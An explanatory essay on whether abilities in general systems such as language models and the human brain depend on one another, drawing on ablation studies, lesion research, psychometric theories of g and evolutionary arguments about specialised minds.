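# Whether the abilities of a general machine intelligence depend on one another, and what that means for specialised and general designs

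## What it means for abilities to be entangled, and how to test it

A general-purpose learning system acquires many different abilities with one shared set of parts. The human brain is one example. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a more recent one. The same model can summarise a medical trial, draft a contract and repair faulty code. How such abilities depend on one another inside the system is an open question in psychology, neuroscience and machine learning. The answer matters for deciding whether to build one general machine or many specialised ones.

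Entanglement is the degree to which removing or weakening ability in one domain lowers ability in others, and it can range from none to total. For example, if a system good at medicine, law and code lost its ability in medicine and became worse at law and code as a result, those abilities would be entangled. A domain is a set of tasks that a study treats as one unit, such as medicine, Spanish or arithmetic. Researchers have to decide where each domain ends, and the result depends on their decision. It may be possible to remove ability in medicine with little effect on law, but removing ability in cardiology will weaken the rest of medicine.

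### How a model gets its abilities

Ablation means switching off part of a trained neural network, such as a language model, to see which abilities fall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes neural networks as layers of connected processing units called neurons, loosely inspired by those of the brain, with a "weight" for the strength of each connection. The weights make up nearly all of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has many billions of them. Each neuron combines the numbers that reach it and passes on a result, its activation. To ablate a neuron, a researcher fixes its activation at zero, which in effect switches it off.

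In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network is given an enormous body of text and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one), while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right token more probable. The loss is the average error, so lower is better. For a single token, it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as clinical notes. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers test the trained model with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a marking scheme. A common one is GSM8K, a set of school-level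 word problems in mathematics.

A general system handles many domains with shared parts. "Specialised system" is a looser term, because engineers make one in three ways. They can train a network from scratch on a single domain, or nearly so. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), for example, describes a language model trained from scratch with Tamil as its main language. They can adapt a general model by fine-tuning it or by pruning the parts that the domain does not need. Or they can leave a general model's parameters alone and equip it with a law library to search, a calculator or a page of instructions. According to *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025), most domain-specific models today are fine-tuned general models. An equipped model still has every ability it started with, and an adapted one starts from whatever its general parent learned, so we can learn what other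 knowledge a domain needs only from networks trained from scratch.

### Four claims

People who call abilities "connected" may mean any of four things:

1. Systems that score well on one ability tend to score well on the others.
2. Within one system, different abilities use the same parts.
3. Learning one ability makes another better (transfer) or worse (interference).
4. Abilities compete for a fixed capacity, so that more of one leaves room for less of another.

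Correlation between scores is a property of a group of systems, while the other claims concern what happens inside a single system. The general factor in psychology is based on such correlations. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe how abilities correlate, not simply how many there are.

Abilities can be correlated without sharing any parts. For example, three companies could each sell an assistant made of three separate programs, one for medicine, one for law and one for programming, that share no code. A company with more money to spend could make all three of its programs better, so the abilities would be correlated across the assistants.

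| Company | Medicine | Law | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small budget | 40 | 45 | 42 |
| Medium budget | 60 | 63 | 61 |
| Large budget | 80 | 84 | 79 |

The scores in any two columns correlate at above 0.99. Yet if the richest company deletes its medical program, its law score stays at 84 and its code score at 79. The correlation came from money, which is not part of the assistant. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* raises the same question about real models, namely whether the single dimension behind most benchmark scores is "deep", the mark of one underlying ability, or merely "contingent".

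Shared parts and transfer are harder to tell apart. The essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* contrasts a compact intelligence, in which one algorithm serves every domain, with an ensemble of narrow algorithms, and predicts that improvement in one domain will carry over to others only in the compact case. That is plausible, but if medicine and law use the same weights, training on medicine can either improve those weights for law or overwrite them. A sharp fall in a network's old abilities when it trains on something new is called catastrophic forgetting. Transfer can also happen without lasting dependence. A child who has learned Latin may pick up Spanish faster, then forget the Latin and speak Spanish no worse.

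Competition for capacity looks like interference, since in both cases one ability falls while another rises. But competition should ease as the network grows, whereas two domains can interfere even in a network with spare capacity. Limited capacity also need not make skills damage one another. In the theory of *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024), a network learns skills in turn, starting with the most common, and each skill draws on limited time, data or parameters while hardly interacting with the rest. A rare skill may then go unlearned because these resources run out before its turn. The paper presents the extension of this picture from its simplified model to how neural networks discover features as speculation.

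### The damage table

The direct way to test whether abilities share parts is to disable some parts and measure how the model's abilities change. Researchers find the neurons that a model relies on for medicine, switch them off, and test the model on medicine, law and code. They then repeat this with the neurons for law and with those for code. The results form a damage table, with a row for each domain removed and a column for each domain tested.

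Activity alone does not show whether an ability depends on a neuron. The Tamil project counted a neuron as selective for Tamil script if at least 16 of its 20 strongest activations, over a fixed sample of text, fell in Tamil-script passages. By that count, 44% of the model's active neurons were selective, compared with 14% in each of three Gemma 4 models from Google. But *Agaram 2.5B* warns that the count does not measure knowledge, or whether a neuron is used exclusively for one language. A neuron may respond strongly to Tamil and contribute nothing to the model's ability in Tamil, or it may serve English as well. Switching the neuron off shows which abilities depend on it.

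Any damage does some general harm, though, and this has to come off the result. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, define each cell of the table as a difference:

net damage to domain *d* from removing domain *d′* = (loss on *d* with the neurons of *d′* off) − (loss on *d* with equally many random neurons off)

They first exclude the 0.1% of neurons that are most active across all domains, because removing those degrades every ability at once. On benchmarks, they measure accuracy instead of loss.

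In an invented example, a model scores 80 in medicine, 75 in law and 70 in code. Switching off a random 2% of its neurons lowers those scores by 3, 3 and 4 points. Switching off the 2% that matter most for medicine lowers them by 33, 23 and 22. Subtracting the random damage gives the medicine row: 30, 20 and 18. The same method gives the other rows.

Net points lost, entangled system:

| Domain removed | Medicine | Law | Code |
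|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 30 | 20 | 18 |
| Law | 22 | 31 | 19 |
| Code | 20 | 21 | 35 |

Now take another model with the same starting scores and the same random damage.

Net points lost, separable system:

| Domain removed | Medicine | Law | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Law | 2 | 31 | 1 |
| Code | 0 | −1 | 35 |

The diagonals are identical, so a researcher who removed medicine and tested only medicine would find a 30-point loss in both systems and learn nothing about entanglement. The systems differ only off the diagonal, where the mean loss is 20 points in the entangled system and half a point in the separable one. The −1 means that removing code hurt law slightly less than removing random neurons did.

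Armstrong and his co-authors summarise a table by dividing the diagonal mean by the off-diagonal mean, which here gives 32/20 = 1.6 for the entangled system and 32/0.5 = 64 for the separable one. The ratio is useful but unstable when the spillover is small. Halving the separable system's off-diagonal mean to 0.25 points would double the ratio to 128, yet nobody using the model could tell the difference, so it is better to look at the two means as well. For a measured table, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports average drops of 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains.

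Every entry in the table, including the diagonal, can also be near zero. This means that cutting the chosen neurons had about the same effect as cutting random ones. The ability may be spread so thinly over the network that there are no particular neurons to cut, or the search may have picked the wrong neurons, and the table alone is not enough to tell which.

Two experiments show why targeted damage should be compared with random damage. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), damaging one component of a small model's attention mechanism, which relates the words of a text to one another, cut the average length of its replies from 27.4 to 2.9. Random damage of the same size left the average at 27.3, so the effect was specific to that component. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite result for units chosen for their role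 in syntax. Removing these units from the hidden states, the running representation that each layer passes to the next, lowered accuracy. That drop alone would have suggested that the model handles syntax in those units, but removing random units from the same place lowered accuracy about as much.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) uses low-importance neurons as its baseline in tests of six models that send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Switching off the tenth of neurons ranked most important for code cut scores on two programming benchmarks to 0.40% or less in all six models, while switching off the same number of low-importance neurons left scores within five points of the originals. The models clearly need the high-importance neurons for code. But the low-importance neurons were selected as the ones whose removal does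 the least harm, so the contrast is probably larger than it would be with randomly chosen neurons. Some neurons in the code set are also used by other domains, so the collapse in code scores doesn't prove that only code depends on the set.

Random removal has its own problems, including noise. In one of Armstrong's models, switching off random neurons raised the score on GSM8K from 30.7% to 36.0%, which Armstrong and colleagues attributed to chance in a limited sample of questions. Averaging over several random draws or using a longer test reduces this noise. Another problem is that targeted removal usually damages more of the model than random removal does. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), removing a shared core made the model's text prediction fail almost completely. The paper suggests removing parts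 in graded doses and comparing removals that lower overall performance by the same amount.

In the entangled table above, law may have lost 20 points because legal and medical reasoning have something in common, or because the "medical" neurons included some that every task needs, such as those used to read the question. Both count as entanglement under the definition, but a more careful cut could avoid the second.

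### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists studied this problem in patients long before language models existed. A patient who has lost one ability and kept another shows a single dissociation. The lost ability may just have been harder, so a single dissociation doesn't prove that the two abilities have separate machinery. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, give the example of walking and running. Many people can walk but not run, because running demands more of the same legs and lungs.

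The remedy is to look for the opposite case too. In a double dissociation, one case has lost ability A and kept B, while another has lost B and kept A. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces the idea to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber in 1955 and illustrates it with two well-known patients. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient HM could still repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted the theory of the time, which held that long-term memory depends on short-term memory and something else. But after a head injury, the patient KF could recall only the first of two digits and still learned new material normally. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice called the case theoretically impossible when he first heard of it.

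Shallice later showed that a double dissociation has to be defined carefully. Suppose that two tasks draw on one shared resource. As damage to it increases, performance on task X holds up well at first and then collapses, while performance on task Y declines steadily. A mildly damaged patient might score 90 on X and 70 on Y, and a severely damaged one 20 on X and 40 on Y. The first patient does better on X than on Y, and the second does better on Y than on X. This looks like a double dissociation, but there is only one resource, and the severely damaged patient is worse at both tasks. A single resource cannot produce a cross-over between patients, where the first beats the second on X and the second beats the first on Y.

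*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* credits the proof to Schmidt and Biafora. Let *p* be the amount of the resource a patient has left, and let *f(p)* and *g(p)* be the scores on tasks X and Y, neither of which falls as *p* rises. If patient 1 beats patient 2 on X, then *f(p₁) > f(p₂)*, so *p₁ > p₂*. If patient 2 also beats patient 1 on Y, then *p₂ > p₁*, which is a contradiction.

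The invented entangled table passes this test. Medicine loses more points when medicine is removed (30) than when law is removed (22), and law loses more when law is removed (31) than when medicine is removed (20). So a single common resource can't account for all the losses. But only the separable table shows a full double dissociation, which requires each removal to leave the other ability largely intact. In the entangled table, the other ability still loses at least 20 points.

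A full double dissociation does not prove that there are separate modules. Chater and Ganis took a simple memory circuit that can either repeat its input or hold on to the last one, and damaged it in 30 ways. Five kinds of damage abolished only the repeating, nine only the holding, and sixteen both. This is a clear double dissociation, yet no section of the circuit is used for only one task. Similarly, *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* fits a human double dissociation with a memory model that has no separate verbal and spatial modules. Davies concludes that separate modules are at most the best explanation of such a pattern and can never be deduced from it.

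The objection has less force for entanglement, which concerns whether a loss spreads, not how the machine is laid out. Five kinds of damage to the circuit stopped the repeating and left the holding intact. But more than half of the cuts removed both abilities, so whether a loss spreads depends on where the cut is made. The results in every damage table therefore depend on the method of removal as well as the system.

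### Never learned, removed or suppressed

A system that shows no medical ability may never have learned medicine, may have learned it and later lost it, or may still have the ability but not use it. Its abilities in law and coding can differ between these cases.

If developers leave medical text out of the training data, which is called data filtering, the model misses whatever medicine would have taught it about law and code, but it can use the capacity that medicine would have taken up. Filtering therefore measures both transfer between abilities and competition for capacity. If developers instead train on everything and remove medicine afterwards, law and code keep what they gained from medicine but lose any parts they shared with it. Removing medicine might damage much of a model's ability at law even if a model trained without medicine does perfectly well at it, because the filtered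 model would have used the shared neurons for law.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that neural networks learned only when they also trained on simpler ones. The networks received strings of zeros and ones and had to tell whether the number of ones in certain positions was odd or even. Four basic tasks each used a different four positions, and a composite task used all sixteen. When training mixed basic and composite tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within two billion examples. When training included only the composite task, none of 40 did, although each round contained as many composite examples as in the mixed training. The researchers call the task "fairly contrived" and note that self-driving cars work without training on a broad range of text, so the result is evidence that such dependence can exist, but not that it is common.

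The researchers also pruned networks that had learned two unrelated composite tasks, trying to keep one ability and remove the other. Often some of the unwanted ability came back after a little more training, which means that the two had shared neurons. In other networks with the same design and tasks but a different random start, pruning removed it permanently. At least in small networks, then, how entangled two abilities are depends partly on chance during training rather than on the tasks themselves.

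Suppression is the weakest condition of the three. A developer can train a model to decline medical questions without removing what it knows about medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs from models with safeguards by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. If this sort of training leaves a model's abilities in law and coding intact, that is no evidence that they could survive the loss of its medical knowledge, because the model still has that knowledge.

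One way to tell the conditions apart is to retrain the model and see how fast the missing ability returns. Michaud and his co-authors used this reasoning to check how pruning had affected the network's ability on the composite task they wanted to keep. A thousand steps of training on that task were too few to learn it from scratch, so when a pruned network recovered it in that time, part of the mechanism must have survived.

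## Human test scores and brain injuries

Researchers have studied human intelligence for longer than any other general system, and two kinds of evidence about it seem to conflict. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests that their abilities have something in common. Yet some people with brain injuries lose one ability almost completely and keep others that look closely related.

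### Why test scores correlate

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and were also better at telling musical notes apart. Psychologists have since found positive correlations of this kind in almost every collection of mental tests, and they call the pattern the positive manifold. Spearman explained it with a single general factor, *g*. In its simplest form, his theory splits each score into two parts:

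score on test *i* = λᵢ × *g* + a part specific to test *i*

The number λᵢ is the test's loading, which measures how strongly the test reflects *g*. If scores and *g* are on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, if every pair of tests correlates at 0.4, each loading is √0.4, or about 0.63, and *g* accounts for 40% of the variance in people's scores. In broad collections of real tests, the share is usually between 40% and 50%. The remaining 50% to 60% comes from narrower abilities, factors specific to each test and measurement error.

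Many psychologists treat *g* as a real ability inside each person, which *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes as the core of *g*-theory. On that view, an injury that lowered *g* would lower every test score in proportion to its loading on *g*. But an injury could also damage an ability specific to one test and leave the other scores unchanged, so the theory allows narrow losses as well as broad ones.

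Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the same correlations could arise without any general ability. He supposed that the mind contains many small elements, which *How Executive Processes Explain the Overlap* calls "bonds", and that each test draws on a sample of them. If there are 1,000 independent bonds and each of ten tests uses 400 chosen at random, any two tests will share about 160. Their scores will then correlate at about 160/400, or 0.4, as in Spearman's case. But the chance that all ten tests use a given bond is 0.4¹⁰, about one in 10,000, so there is probably no bond that all ten use. An injury that destroyed every bond behind one test would also destroy about 40% of the bonds behind each of the others. A loss could be confined to one test only if the injury hit bonds that few other tests used.

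A third explanation puts the cause in childhood. According to van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, mental processes start out unrelated and help one another to grow. A larger vocabulary makes reading easier, for example, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. The model borrows its equations from ecology, where they describe populations of species that benefit each other. For two processes that each give the other a boost of 0.2, growth stops when

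*x₁* = *K₁* + 0.2*x₂* and *x₂* = *K₂* + 0.2*x₁*

where *x* is the final level of a process and *K* is the level it would have reached alone. With both *K*s at 10, each process ends at 12.5. If the *K*s vary independently and equally from person to person, the final levels still correlate at 0.38. This is close to the 0.4 of the other two examples, so the correlations can't show which explanation is right.

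The mutual-help theory, or mutualism, predicts different effects of an injury depending on when the helping stops. If it continues throughout life, destroying one process should make the other fall from 12.5 towards 10. If it happens only during development, an adult could lose one process and keep the other at 12.5. In either case, there is no *g* for an injury to damage. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, conclude that *g* would then be an index with no causal role, and that looking for it in the brain would be useless.

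In *Process Overlap Theory*, Kovacs and Conway (2016) keep Thomson's idea of overlapping samples but propose that some processes are used far more widely than others. The widely used ones are executive processes, which direct attention and control what a person holds in mind. Other processes serve a single domain, such as language or spatial reasoning. A test question usually needs both kinds, although *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* stresses that no single process is necessary for every question. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* adds that a person can make up for a weak process within a domain by using others from the same domain, but cannot make up for a weak executive process in this way.

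In a simplified version of process overlap theory, the chance of answering a question is the chance of meeting its executive demands multiplied by the chance of meeting its domain demands. If these are 0.9 and 0.8 for both verbal and spatial questions, a person solves 72% of each. An injury that cuts the chance of meeting verbal demands to 0.2 lowers the verbal score to 18% and leaves the spatial score at 72%. An injury that cuts the chance of meeting executive demands to 0.3 lowers both scores to 24%. The theory therefore predicts that some injuries will have narrow effects and others broad ones, depending on which processes they damage.

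An experiment with distracting tasks gives this some support. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports that people did worse on a difficult reasoning test when a second task occupied their executive control, but not when it occupied only their short-term store for words or for images. Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that IQ is an index of specific abilities and does not reflect an underlying general one. On their view, an IQ score summarises several abilities, much as a price index summarises prices.

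### Calculation without grammar

Aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, is a useful test case because many theorists have thought that other kinds of thinking depend on language. Arithmetic could plausibly be one of them. People learn multiplication tables as strings of words, and a calculation such as 59 − 13 is structured rather like a sentence, since reversing the order changes the meaning.

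Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men in their fifties who had severe aphasia and extensive damage to the left side of the brain, at least three years after their illness. The researchers asked them to match sentences such as "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man" to pictures. None of the men scored better than they would have by guessing, about 50 out of 100. The men then solved subtraction and division problems in which order also mattered, such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59.

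| Patient | Spoken sentences (of 100) | Subtraction (of 40) | Division (of 40) | Brackets (of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.A. | 49 | 40 | 37 | 45 |
| S.O. | 32 | 35 | 34 | 52 |
| P.R. | 38 | 37 | 38 | 43 |

The bracket problems included expressions such as 36 ÷ (3 × 2), which equals 6 but comes out as 24 if one ignores the brackets and works from left to right. The men made some mistakes on these problems, but only seven of their 192 answers showed the left-to-right error. They could also multiply by 13, 15 and 18, whose tables they had never learned by heart, scoring 32 to 36 out of 36. S.A. and S.O. were poor at handling number words, so they were probably not calculating in words.

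Brain scans of healthy people had linked multiplication to the angular gyrus, a region towards the back of the left hemisphere. But S.A. and P.R. multiplied well despite damage there, while S.O., whose angular gyrus was intact, had the most trouble. So the region can be active during multiplication without being necessary for it.

Varley and colleagues point out that the men's scores could mean either that language and arithmetic have separate machinery for handling structure, or that they share machinery the men could no longer use for language. The men were adults who had learned arithmetic before they lost their grammar, and one was a former university professor with advanced mathematical training. A child might still need language to learn arithmetic. Without scores from before the illness, nobody can say how much arithmetic ability the men had lost.

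Other forms of reasoning can survive too. In earlier work, Varley and Siegal found that a man who had lost his grammar still understood that other people can hold false beliefs. When he knew that a familiar container held something unexpected, he realised that a newcomer would expect the usual contents.

However, many people with aphasia do have trouble with numbers. *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* (2026) found largely good number skills in four participants, severe impairment in two and a mix of strengths and weaknesses in the rest. The review *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* (2026) describes 14 patients with a progressive form of aphasia who were much worse at calculation than 28 healthy people. The gap in overall number skills remained after the researchers controlled for language ability, so poor language alone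 doesn't seem to explain it.

These cases don't contradict Varley's. A stroke or a spreading disease can damage two neighbouring systems at once, so abilities that are lost together need not share any parts. Varley's three men calculate well without grammar, which shows that adult arithmetic can work without it, but three cases are too few to show how often this happens.

Savants have a developmental disability and low scores on most mental tests, but one outstanding skill, such as music, drawing or naming the weekday of a distant date. This shows that a narrow skill can reach a high level without strong abilities elsewhere. Savants are weaker evidence about entanglement than the aphasia cases, because they usually haven't lost an ability. The skill and the disability developed together, often with years of intense practice on the same material. Savants are also rare, and they attract attention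 because their abilities are so uneven. A low score doesn't mean that an ability is absent, and a savant who names weekdays may rely on a good memory.

### Damage with broader effects

Some injuries do affect a wide range of tasks. Most of the research on them concerns fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems when past learning is little help. Psychologists usually measure it with puzzles made of shapes or letters, and scores on these puzzles correlate strongly with *g*. In brain scans, a group of frontal and parietal regions called the multiple-demand network becomes more active during many kinds of difficult task. Some of these regions are next to language areas, so older studies of frontal injuries could not easily separate the effects of damage to each.

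In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the two systems' contributions to fluid intelligence in 80 patients with brain injuries. They mapped the multiple-demand network from scans of 63 healthy people doing a spatial memory task, and the language system from scans of 220 people reading sentences and strings of made-up words. They then laid each patient's injury over both maps to estimate how much of each system it had destroyed. They also estimated each patient's fluid intelligence before the injury from age and a reading test, and compared that estimate with the patient's current score.

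Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network tended to lose more fluid intelligence (*r* = −0.30), while damage to the language system made no measurable difference (*r* = 0.04). On a test of verbal fluency, in which patients listed words beginning with a given letter, language damage was associated with lower scores (*r* = −0.28) and multiple-demand damage was not. The researchers call this pattern a double dissociation.

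The separation between fluid intelligence and fluency is less clear than it sounds. The two scores were correlated (*r* = 0.41), and Woolgar and colleagues removed the part of each fluency score that fluid intelligence could predict before testing the effect of brain damage on it. That correction would hide some of any harm that multiple-demand damage did to fluency. They also excluded patients with obvious aphasia, so the study can't show what the most severe language damage would do. A correlation of −0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in how much fluid intelligence patients lost.

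Larger studies agree that the location of a brain injury matters, but disagree about which areas are important. Gläscher, Rudrauf and colleagues (2010), in *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, calculated *g* from several tests in 241 patients and linked low scores to damage to a limited network of frontal and parietal areas and the fibres between them. Ralph Adolphs, one of the researchers, said in a Caltech statement that general intelligence could have depended on the whole brain, but that this was not what they found.

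*Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) compared 227 patients with brain injuries to 165 healthy people on 12 puzzles from a standard test. Only the 146 patients with frontal injuries did worse than the healthy group, and those with damage on the right did worst. Contrary to Woolgar's result, scores did not depend on whether, or how much, an injury affected the multiple-demand network.

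Part of this disagreement may come from how the studies measured damage. Woolgar's team estimated the volume of network tissue that each patient had lost. Cipolotti and colleagues instead calculated what share of the injury fell inside the network. A small injury entirely inside the network would count as 100%, while a much larger one that destroyed more of the network could count as 40%. Only 23 of the 176 patients with usable scans had no damage to the network, so the comparison group was also small. The evidence for the frontal lobes' role therefore looks stronger than the evidence for the network's exact boundaries.

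### What the injuries say about *g*

In *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability* (2021), Protzko and Colom used evidence from brain injuries to choose between explanations of the positive manifold, the positive correlations among scores on different mental tests. They argue that damage to one area of the cortex lowers particular abilities and leaves others that correlate with them intact. This counts against any theory in which a loss in one ability must spread to others, and they reject mutualism for this reason. They favour models in which *g* exists alongside narrower abilities, or a version of Thomson's bonds.

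Their argument works against mutualism only if the processes still support each other in adults. It also isn't clear that the argument should count against models in which tests sample shared processes, which they also reject. One of these, process overlap theory, predicts narrow losses whenever an injury damages a process that serves a single domain. An injury that badly damaged executive processes but lowered only one kind of test score would refute the theory.

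Losses are not always as local as Protzko and Colom suggest. According to *Mapping correlated neurological deficits after stroke*, strokes usually produce one of a few clusters of problems, and tasks that share mental operations tend to suffer together. But in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022) report that loss of fluid intelligence, which many tasks draw on, predicts poor scores on several standard tests of executive control but not on a more lifelike task.

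The evidence from test scores and injuries is compatible, because scores can correlate across people if many tests draw on a few widely used processes, even if most of what each test requires is specific to it. An injury to one of those shared processes should lower many scores, while an injury to the grammar system may barely affect arithmetic. In a damage table for the adult brain, the rows would differ greatly. The evidence from injuries rules out the strongest form of entanglement, in which every ability depends on every other, but it doesn't yet show whether the correlations come from a real *g* or a set of overlapping processes.

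Researchers also disagree about how separate language is. *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain* (2025) rejects the view of Evelina Fedorenko, a co-author of Woolgar's study, that language occupies a small network of its own. If the critics are right, Woolgar's map missed part of the language system, which weakens the finding that damage to that system spares fluid intelligence. The objection applies less to the evidence from the three men with aphasia, because Varley's team tested their grammar directly.

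### Are experts general thinkers?

In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) argues that human expertise is an "archipelago" of separate skills. He is replying to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), who wrote that real intelligence does more with less by using analogy to apply a few general ideas to many problems. They contrast this with a collection of calculators, each built for its own task. Kilov thinks the collection of calculators fairly describes most human experts.

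His evidence comes from studies of how poorly skills carry over from one task to another. Radiologists, who search medical images for a living, were no better than other people at finding Waldo in *Where's Waldo?* pictures. Neurologists did badly at diagnosing heart patients. Chess experts remember positions from real games far better than novices do, but most of that advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, stronger players had more trouble adapting than weaker ones.

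Kilov also describes a well-known experiment on analogy by Gick and Holyoak. People had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had already read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. In one version, only three of 15 found the solution without being told to use the story. When the researchers told people to use it, 100% succeeded in one experiment and 76% in another.

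These results are good evidence that practice in one skill often does little for another, but much weaker evidence that skills rely on separate mechanisms. Radiology and chess both require concentration, so a frontal brain injury might harm both skills even if training in one never improved the other. Gick and Holyoak's participants could also use the analogy once somebody pointed it out, so most of them lacked only the ability to notice it. Kilov replies that noticing takes specialised knowledge, but accepts that experts sometimes transfer ideas between fields.

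Kilov's view is harder to reconcile with the positive manifold, the tendency of people who are good at one mental test to be good at others. If skills were entirely separate, something else would have to explain this tendency, and differences in schooling or health could partly do so. But how quickly people learn a skill may depend on broader abilities even if the finished skill is narrow. One of the surgical studies that Kilov cites, by Wanzel and colleagues, examined how visual-spatial ability affects the learning of complex operations. Krakauer and his co-authors point out that people can pick up a new task from a few minutes of spoken instruction, while other primates need long training by trial and error. Kilov's evidence mostly concerns what people can do after years of practice, whereas tests of fluid intelligence use problems that nobody has practised, and patients with frontal injuries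 do badly on those problems.

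## Why evolution might favour specialised or general minds

The human brain seems to contain both machinery for single abilities, such as grammar, and processes used in many tasks. Some evolutionary psychologists argue that natural selection should produce mostly specialised machinery. If they are right, a general mind is inefficient, and a collection of specialised mechanisms would usually outperform it. Their opponents argue that when environments change, a specialised mechanism may be useless by the time it has evolved.

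### The case for specialised minds

In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that parts of the mind are modules. According to *Modularity in cognition*, he listed nine features that he thought might be typical of them, including speed, automatic operation and domain specificity. Another was encapsulation, which means that a module cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind. In some visual illusions, for example, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Fodor was describing perception and language. He thought reasoning was different, because anything a person knows may bear on what they should believe.

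Evolutionary psychologists later applied the idea to the whole mind, but they used "module" more loosely, to mean any mechanism specialised for one function, whether or not it has Fodor's other features. *Modularity in cognition* argues that critics have largely failed to engage with this meaning. A module in this sense can still rely on parts that other mechanisms use, so a mind made of such modules could still have entangled abilities.

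A learner that works by trial and error needs a way to tell success from failure. In *Origins of domain specificity*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) argue that no single test of success would have kept our ancestors alive, because what counts as a mistake differs between domains. Having sex with a close relative is a mistake, but so is refusing to help one when helping takes little effort. A learner that generalised from the first mistake to "avoid relatives" would make the second. They conclude that the mind needs a separate mechanism for each domain that has its own definition of success.

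Some of what our ancestors needed to know was also impossible to learn in one lifetime. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that natural selection favours helping a relative when

*C* < *r* × *B*

where *C* is the cost to the helper, *B* is the benefit to the relative, and *r* is how closely they are related (one half for a brother or sister). Costs and benefits are in numbers of offspring. Suppose that helping her brother would cost a woman two children and give him three. By Hamilton's rule she should not help, since 2 is more than 1.5. But her mother is equally related to both of them and gains whenever *B* is larger than *C*, so she should urge her daughter to help. The brother should urge it too. The woman can't observe the right answer, and her family's advice points away from it. Over thousands of generations, though, inherited tendencies close to the rule would spread, so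 evolution could supply what no individual could learn.

A learner with no built-in knowledge also faces a huge number of possibilities. With ten possible actions at each of ten steps, there are ten billion sequences, and trying them all at one per second would take over 300 years. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The psychological foundations of culture*, make the same objection to minds without built-in content. They add the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which facts matter to a decision without checking them all.

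Even where a general mechanism could solve a problem, Cosmides and Tooby expect a specialised one to do it faster and more reliably, because it doesn't have to compromise between tasks. Vervet monkeys, for example, have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A monkey should climb a tree to escape a leopard, look up or dive into the bushes for an eagle, and stand on its hind legs to search the grass for a snake. With a single call, the listeners wouldn't know which of these to do.

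These arguments are strong against a mind that starts with no knowledge or preferences, but weaker against one with many innate preferences and a single general way of learning how to satisfy them. Hunger, pain and disgust can each define a different kind of mistake, while one learning process uses all three. Cosmides and Tooby point out that a woman who chose a mate by her tastes in food would choose a very strange one. This shows that she needs two sets of preferences, but not that she needs two ways of learning. Cosmides and Tooby also accept that some mechanisms may be general, provided that they work among many specialised ones.

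Language models can learn many domains using one definition of error. Pretraining uses the same loss for medical text as for legal text. The argument about our ancestors may still hold, because they had to survive rather than predict text, and a model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. But the argument depends on what the learner has to achieve and how much experience it gets.

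Even if a mind were made entirely of specialised parts, its abilities could still look dependent on one another when researchers tested it on school subjects or professions. Cosmides and Tooby write that the mind did not evolve to play chess, program computers or do statistics, and that such activities probably call on "a wide and somewhat idiosyncratic array of mechanisms". The same is true of medicine and law. If each uses dozens of evolved mechanisms, they will probably share some, and losing a shared mechanism could damage both.

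### What generalists pay

Ecologists make a similar argument about whole species. An insect species that eats one kind of plant can evolve mouthparts and digestion suited to that plant, while a species that eats ten kinds has to compromise. If the compromise leaves the generalist less well adapted to every plant it eats, a specialist should outcompete it on each of them.

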